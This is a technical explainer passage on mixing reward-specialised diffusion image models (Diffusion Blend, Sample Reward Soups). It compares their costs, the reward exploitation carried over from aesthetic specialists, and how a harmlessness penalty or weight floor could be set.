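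When specialist k draws its next step from a bell curve with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the method combines the curves as follows:

1/σ² = Σ wₖ/σₖ², and μ = σ² · Σ (wₖ/σₖ²)·μₖ

If all the variances are equal, μ is the ordinary weighted average that Diffusion Blend uses. Otherwise, specialists whose steps are less random get more weight. The researchers set the noise level to 0.8 for their ImageReward specialist and 1.0 for their VILA specialist, so at nominally equal weights the formula gives the ImageReward specialist 61% of the weight.

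The proof of exactness applies only to specialists trained on the new objective. The experiments used specialists trained with DPOK, whose objective depends on how the model being tuned would complete the picture, so the tested mixtures were still approximate.

In a test on 25 prompts with 32 pictures each, the method scored 0.61 on ImageReward and 0.26 on VILA at equal weights. Rewarded Soups scored 0.38 and 0.04 at the same weights, and the untuned model scored 0.22 and −0.15. No model was trained on the weighted sum, so these results do not show how much performance is lost by mixing.

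### Scoring pictures instead of training specialists

*Sample Reward Soups* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorers during generation, without further training the generator. At each denoising step, it generates 30 random variations of the next half-finished picture, predicts the finished picture from each, and scores the prediction. It then multiplies each variation's noise by its score and averages the results to find a direction that tends to raise the reward. Like DDPO, it works with any program that returns a score.

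To offer several balances, a developer could repeat this search for every set of weights. Sample Reward Soups instead searches once per reward and combines the resulting directions for each balance. This works early in generation because all the pictures start from the same noise and are still similar. After 20 of the 50 steps, the method searches separately for each balance, using the true weighted sum of the rewards.

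For two rewards and six balances, including the two that each use only one reward, the method needed 10,200 scores per prompt, compared with 15,000 for searching on the weighted sum throughout. It needs fewer scores only when producing pictures for several balances at once, because for a single balance both methods need 30 scores from each reward at every step.

| Method | Tuned models needed | Scores needed during generation | Reported generation time |
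|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | One per reward | No | 5.5 seconds, the same as the untuned model |
| Diffusion Blend | One per reward | No | 11.1 seconds with two specialists |
| Diffusion Blend, one specialist per step | One per reward | No | 5.6 seconds |
| Step-level method | One per reward | No | 10.1 seconds with two specialists (untuned: 5.1) |
| Sample Reward Soups | None | Yes | 21.1 minutes for six balances |

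None of these methods needs the scorers' gradients during generation. Sample Reward Soups takes about three and a half minutes per picture, mostly because it has to decode the compressed pictures before scoring them. That may suit a developer who wants to try a new reward without training a model, but it is too slow for most interactive use.

Yao and colleagues also compared their method, Sample Reward Soups, with models fine-tuned on weighted sums of the aesthetic score and compressibility. They report the results only in a plot, which shows Sample Reward Soups reaching better compromises between the two.

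### The case for training specialists

These methods suggest that single-reward training can still be useful, because the resulting specialist models can be combined later, when someone knows what the picture is for and can choose the balance. Each training run can use prompts that suit its reward, such as prompts with lettering for a spelling check. Adding a reward requires training one new specialist instead of a new model for every balance. Developers can also test each specialist separately and replace a bad one. Ban and colleagues also got their best model by averaging the parameters of two tuned models, although they did not let users change the balance.

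Diffusion Blend provides the best support for this case, since its mixtures came close to models trained separately for each compromise, without further training. But the effect of a user's weights still depends on the scales of the rewards. Cheng and colleagues stretched the VILA scores to a range of −2 to 2 to make them comparable with ImageReward. A poor choice of scale is easier to correct after training, because the user can change the weights and see new pictures immediately.

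### What the specialists bring into the mixture

Each specialist can exploit the flaws in its own reward, and mixing specialists does not reliably remove the damage. Yao and colleagues tuned specialists on the aesthetic score and HPS with TDPO, a reinforcement learning method, and averaged their parameters. They used CLIPScore as a held-out measure of how well images matched their prompts.

| Weight on the aesthetic specialist | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
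|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (untuned: 0.257) | 0.254 | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.211 | 0.113 |

The aesthetic specialist had largely stopped following prompts. Giving the HPS specialist 40% of the weight restored the CLIPScore, but a user who shifted more weight to the aesthetic specialist would quickly lose prompt fidelity.

Guiding an untrained model doesn't fully avoid the problem. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues paired the aesthetic score with PickScore. When they optimised the aesthetic score alone, Sample Reward Soups lowered CLIPScore to 0.224, the same score as a specialist model trained with DDPO.

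Each additional specialist also has to be trained and stored. Storage can be modest, since Cheng and colleagues kept each specialist's changes in a small set of added parameters. Diffusion Blend has to run every specialist at every step, so five rewards would take about five times as long as one. Picking one specialist per step avoids the extra time.

### Why harmlessness needs a floor

A user can reasonably decide how much prompt fidelity to give up for beauty, but a developer who has ruled out gore cannot let the user set the weight on harmlessness to zero. Rame and colleagues endorse "personalization within bounds", which for harmlessness means a minimum weight. Of these methods, only theirs was tested with a safety reward, in the detector experiment.

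The accident scene shows how high the floor might have to be. Suppose the original model draws the four images equally often, β is 0.2, and the user divides a total weight of 1 between fidelity and harmlessness. In the ideal mixture, gory pictures make up 92% of the output when harmlessness has no weight, 73% at a weight of 0.2 and 22% at 0.5. Keeping them below 5% requires a weight of about 0.73. That leaves only 0.27 for fidelity, so C, the safe version of the scene, is 1.3 times as common as D, which shows little of what the user asked for. With full weight on fidelity, C would be 2.7 times as common as D.

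A developer could avoid this loss by putting the same penalty for harm into every specialist's reward and letting users adjust only the other qualities. If specialist k trains on rₖ − λh, where h is the harm score and λ its price, then

Σ wₖ(rₖ − λh) = Σ wₖrₖ − λh

because the weights sum to 1. In the ideal mixture, the user's choice can't lower the price of harm. It also leaves no separate harmlessness specialist for a user to remove. This matters when a developer publishes the models' parameters, because users can then ignore any floor. They could even give a harmlessness specialist a negative weight, and Rame and colleagues' captioning experiments suggest that negative weights can reduce the corresponding reward. A user could still weaken the built-in penalty by mixing in the original model.

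A fixed penalty for harm does not guarantee a fixed rate of harmful pictures. Suppose two specialists each draw the same harmful picture 10% of the time. One draws harmless picture X 89% of the time and harmless picture Y 1% of the time, while the other does the reverse. The ideal equal mixture multiplies their probabilities and takes the square root, which gives 0.1 for the harmful picture and about 0.094 for each harmless one. After rescaling, the harmful picture makes up 35% of the output, because it is the only one that neither specialist makes rare. A developer would therefore have to measure harm across the range of balances users can choose, as well as in each specialist.
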